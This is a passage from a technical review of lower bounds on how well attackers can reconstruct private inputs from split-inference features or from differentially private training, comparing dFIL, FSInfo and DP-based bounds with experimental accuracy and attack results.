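$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Psi(\hat{x}) - \Psi(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_\Psi P\rVert^2\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta_P \Psi + J_\Psi P\, \nabla \log \pi(x)\rVert^2},$$

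where $\Delta_P\Psi$ measures how $\Psi$ curves in the ignored directions. The numerator is large when LPIPS responds strongly to what the encoder discards. An encoder that discards only details LPIPS hardly notices gets a low bound, whatever its pixel error. A second version of the formula covers encoders with noise.

No attack in the experiments beat the LPIPS bounds, but they were much looser than the bounds on MSE. When the encoder sent fewer numbers than the image had, the LPIPS bound barely changed with how much the encoder sent. Hwang and colleagues suggest that splitting the input into more groups of directions than the two they used might tighten the bound. They estimated the terms of the formula from only eight images and replaced the non-smooth parts of the LPIPS network with smooth ones.

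### Tests on digits and photos

Maeng and colleagues first tested their bound on artificial Gaussian data, where $S$ is known. An attack that ignored the prior had an error exactly equal to the Cramér-Rao bound. An attack that used the prior had an error below the Cramér-Rao bound but not below the new bound.

Maeng and colleagues attacked noisy convolutional features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with a search and a trained decoder. The bound held for both attacks when the images were smoothed with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the smoothing noise on CIFAR-10 was only 0.01, the bound failed at a 1/dFIL of about 0.001, where an attack's error fell below it. They suspect that the network estimated the prior badly because the density of nearly natural images changes too abruptly to learn. They advise treating the bound as a guideline when it is not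 exact.

Heavy smoothing makes the bound hold, but for the smoothed image rather than the clean photo. An attacker who recovered the clean photo exactly would still have an error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ against the smoothed image because of the added noise. A bound below 0.0625 therefore does not rule out perfect recovery of the photo.

Hwang and colleagues used less smoothing, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and took the prior from published diffusion models, which already estimate the gradient they needed. They also found that they could check the estimate, because for any real distribution $S$ must be at least as large as the inverse of the covariance matrix in every direction. For a Gaussian value with variance 1, for example, $S$ is 1. An estimate of 0.5 would give a lower bound of 2 on the error without any features, although the baseline guess has an error of 1. The estimates from the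 diffusion models failed this check in some directions, but less often and less badly than those from the 2023 method.

For Gaussian inputs and linear encoders, the best possible attack matched the new bound exactly. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, neither a search nor a trained decoder achieved an error below the bound, which was reasonably tight for linear encoders and for networks split early. It was loosest for trained networks split late. Either the bound does not capture some of the protection that depth provides, or the attacks on deep features were too weak, and Hwang and colleagues leave both possibilities open. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured each attack's error on only 16 images.

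### How close to the baseline is safe

An MSE bound on photos is hard to interpret alone, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with its ceiling, the value it would have if the features contained no information. Their measure is the ratio to ceiling,

$$\mathrm{RTC} = \ln \frac{\text{ceiling}}{\text{bound}}.$$

A lower RTC means more privacy, and an RTC of 0 means the features do not lower the bound. In the two-value example, the ceiling is 1 and the RTC is $\ln(1/0.505) \approx 0.68$.

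When RTC was below 0.01, reconstructed CIFAR-10 photos revealed little, but some MNIST digits were still recognisable at 0.005, where the bound is only half a percent below its ceiling. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues averaged all the training images of each digit. For digits such as 0, 1 and 7, the average closely resembled the individual images, so an attacker who learns only the label can produce a good likeness. The label takes about 3.3 bits, and any encoder that lets the server identify the digit has to send that information. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a paper claiming both accurate classification and no reconstruction on MNIST probably used a weak attack. The label reveals much less on CIFAR-10, because the average cat photo does not look like a particular cat.

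### The cost in accuracy

To reach a chosen dFIL, a device adds noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J)}{n \cdot \mathrm{dFIL}}}.$$

In the two-value example, a 1/dFIL of 10 requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, more than twice the spread of the value. The best attacker then has an error of 0.83 on the first value and 1 on the second. The server receives the same noisy number, so its answers also become less accurate.

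Maeng and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by adding similar noise during training, narrowing the encoder's output with a compression layer, and penalising features that would need a lot of noise for their size. The table shows accuracy with all three changes for a ResNet-18 photo classifier and for DistilBert, a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

| Task and split point | Without noise | 1/dFIL = 10 | 1/dFIL = 100 |
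|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, early | 92.70% | 74.44% | 57.97% |
| CIFAR-10, middle | 92.70% | 91.35% | 84.27% |
| CIFAR-10, late | 92.70% | 92.35% | 87.58% |
| Sentiment, early | 91.04% | 82.80% | 81.88% |
| Sentiment, middle | 91.04% | 83.03% | 82.22% |
| Sentiment, late | 91.04% | 83.03% | 82.82% |

At a 1/dFIL of 10, the photo classifier loses almost no accuracy with a late split but 18 percentage points with an early one. The early layers respond strongly to every pixel, so the device has to add more noise to hide the image. Without the three measures, accuracy with the early split fell to 10.70%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The measures don't always help, since the sentiment classifier with a late split still reached 90.25% accuracy with plain noise at a 1/dFIL of 10.

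At the early sentiment split, an attacker recovered a short film review word for word when 1/dFIL was 0.00001. At 1, the output had errors but still contained the words "charming", "often affecting" and "journey", and at 10 it was gibberish. These results describe only one attack, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the text because tokens have no smooth density.

Maeng and colleagues also compared their noise with differential privacy's on a CIFAR-10 classifier split in the middle, setting both to the same minimum MSE for an unbiased attacker. At a minimum of 0.01, accuracy was 87.5% with their method and 33% with differential privacy. At 0.00001, it was 93.1% and 64.6%, respectively. Differential privacy has to allow for the worst possible input, while dFIL uses the encoder's actual response to each input. Differential privacy's noise also provides protection that a minimum MSE doesn't,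 such as making inputs hard to tell apart.

### What an average over values and people misses

These bounds are averages over people as well as values, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's inputs with an error far below the bound. dFIL can be calculated for each input, and Maeng and colleagues suggest using it to find the inputs that leak most. A device could then add more noise to those inputs or decline to send them. Maeng and colleagues also warn against using dFIL to rank two systems, because the bound may be close to the real risk for one and far from it for the other.

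The bounds on MSE do not cover attribute inference either. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent values with equal variance, and one of them is a person's blood alcohol level. For an encoder that sends only that value, without noise, the 2026 bound is 99.9% of the baseline error. Its RTC of 0.001 would make it look extremely private, but the server would receive the one fact the person wanted to hide. The same could happen with the sound sensor that removed the words but kept the voice.

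### Measuring certainty instead of error

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, define leakage as the attacker's certainty, measured by the negative entropy of the reconstruction given the original. Entropy is large when a quantity is spread over many possible values, so an attacker whose answers vary little for the same photo counts as certain.

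If certainty means low variance in the reconstructions, an attacker who always returns the average photo is perfectly certain despite learning nothing from the features. Deng and colleagues exclude this case by considering only unbiased attackers, the same restriction used in the Cramér-Rao bound.

Nobody can calculate this entropy directly for photos, so they approximate it in several steps. They treat the features as if they had Gaussian noise, and assume that the strongest attacker reaches the Cramér-Rao bound exactly and makes Gaussian errors. They then keep only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and shrink the images to save time. The result is FSInfo:

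$$\mathrm{FSInfo} = -\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,n \log(2\pi e) - \log\det F(x)\,\big].$$

When the matrix is diagonal, its determinant is the product of the information about each value, so one well-hidden value can offset an exposed one. Suppose one encoder gives information of 100 about the first of two values and $10^{-10}$ about the second, while another gives 0.01 about each. The first encoder reveals one value almost completely, and the second encoder reveals almost nothing. But FSInfo is −6.0 for the first encoder and −3.7 for the second, so the first ranks as more private.

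Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between FSInfo and the error of a trained decoder, for both VGG-5 and ResNet-18 classifiers of CIFAR-10 photos. The correlations for dFIL, distance correlation and mutual information were lower. Deng and colleagues calculated each correlation from four split points of one network and measured the error with one type of attack. FSInfo may be a convenient way to compare split points within a network, but it does not give a lower bound on the error of attackers who use a prior.

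Two other approaches aim for real guarantees. Metric differential privacy guarantees only that similar inputs are hard to tell apart. Maeng and colleagues note that it works only for very simple encoders, such as blurring or a single convolutional layer, because calculating how much noise is needed for an arbitrary deep network is computationally intractable. *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding* (Xiao, 2024) uses PAC Privacy, which puts an upper bound on an attacker's chance of success. According to Hwang and colleagues, nobody has tested its bounds against realistic attacks.

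### The same question for training data

Some recent bounds apply to an attacker who tries to reconstruct a training example from a trained model. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, study DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits each example's influence on every update and adds noise. Their attacker sees the model after every update, has all the other training examples, and knows the distribution the examples come from.

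They first calculate how many bits, $\gamma$, the training can reveal about one example, which depends only on the training schedule and the noise. They then estimate the entropy $h$ of the data in bits, with a margin for sampling error. The minimum error follows from a classical result about compression:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, 2^{2(h-\gamma)/n}.$$

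For independent Gaussian values with variance 1, the right-hand side is $2^{-2\gamma/n}$, so one bit of information about a single value can at best reduce its error to a quarter.

Bourne and Allison report the result as the square root of the attacker's squared error, divided by the same quantity for the baseline guess. A ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful. On CelebA's face photos, the ratio was at least 0.513 at a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of 16, so at least 26% of the baseline squared error remained. The classifier was 96.1% accurate at that setting, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. Differential privacy guarantees very little when $\varepsilon$ is 16, since $e^{16}$ is nearly nine million.

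The two-value example shows why such a bound can be loose. An encoder that sends the first value with noise of 0.1 reveals about 3.3 bits. If an attacker could choose which 3.3 bits to receive, they could learn both values with an error of 0.10 each, so the bound is 0.10. The real minimum is 0.505, because all the bits describe the first value. Bourne and Allison name this as one source of looseness in their bounds. A larger source is splitting the image into blocks and assuming that each block could receive all the leaked bits.

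Their method can also measure the error in any chosen part or representation of the example, such as the LPIPS features or one region of a photo, so an analyst could set a minimum error for the face alone. At $\varepsilon = 16$ the ratio for LPIPS was at least 0.588. The bound is still an average over people, and some reconstructions of individual photos in Bourne and Allison's attacks had errors below it.

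Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, ask how weak differential privacy can be before reconstruction becomes possible. They use a variant with a privacy budget $\rho$, where a larger $\rho$ means less protection. For $n$ independent Gaussian values, they prove that any attacker's error is at least a fraction $e^{-2\rho/n}$ of the baseline error. Accurate reconstruction is therefore impossible while $\rho$ is much smaller than $n$. They also built an attack on linear regression that provably succeeds once $\rho$ is much larger than $n$.

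When the data vary along only $s$ directions, the threshold drops from $n$ to $s$. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photo has 150,528 values, so a budget of 10,000 looks safe because the bound guarantees at least 88% of the baseline error. If the photos varied along only 1,000 directions, the same budget would be ten times the threshold, and the bound would guarantee almost no error.
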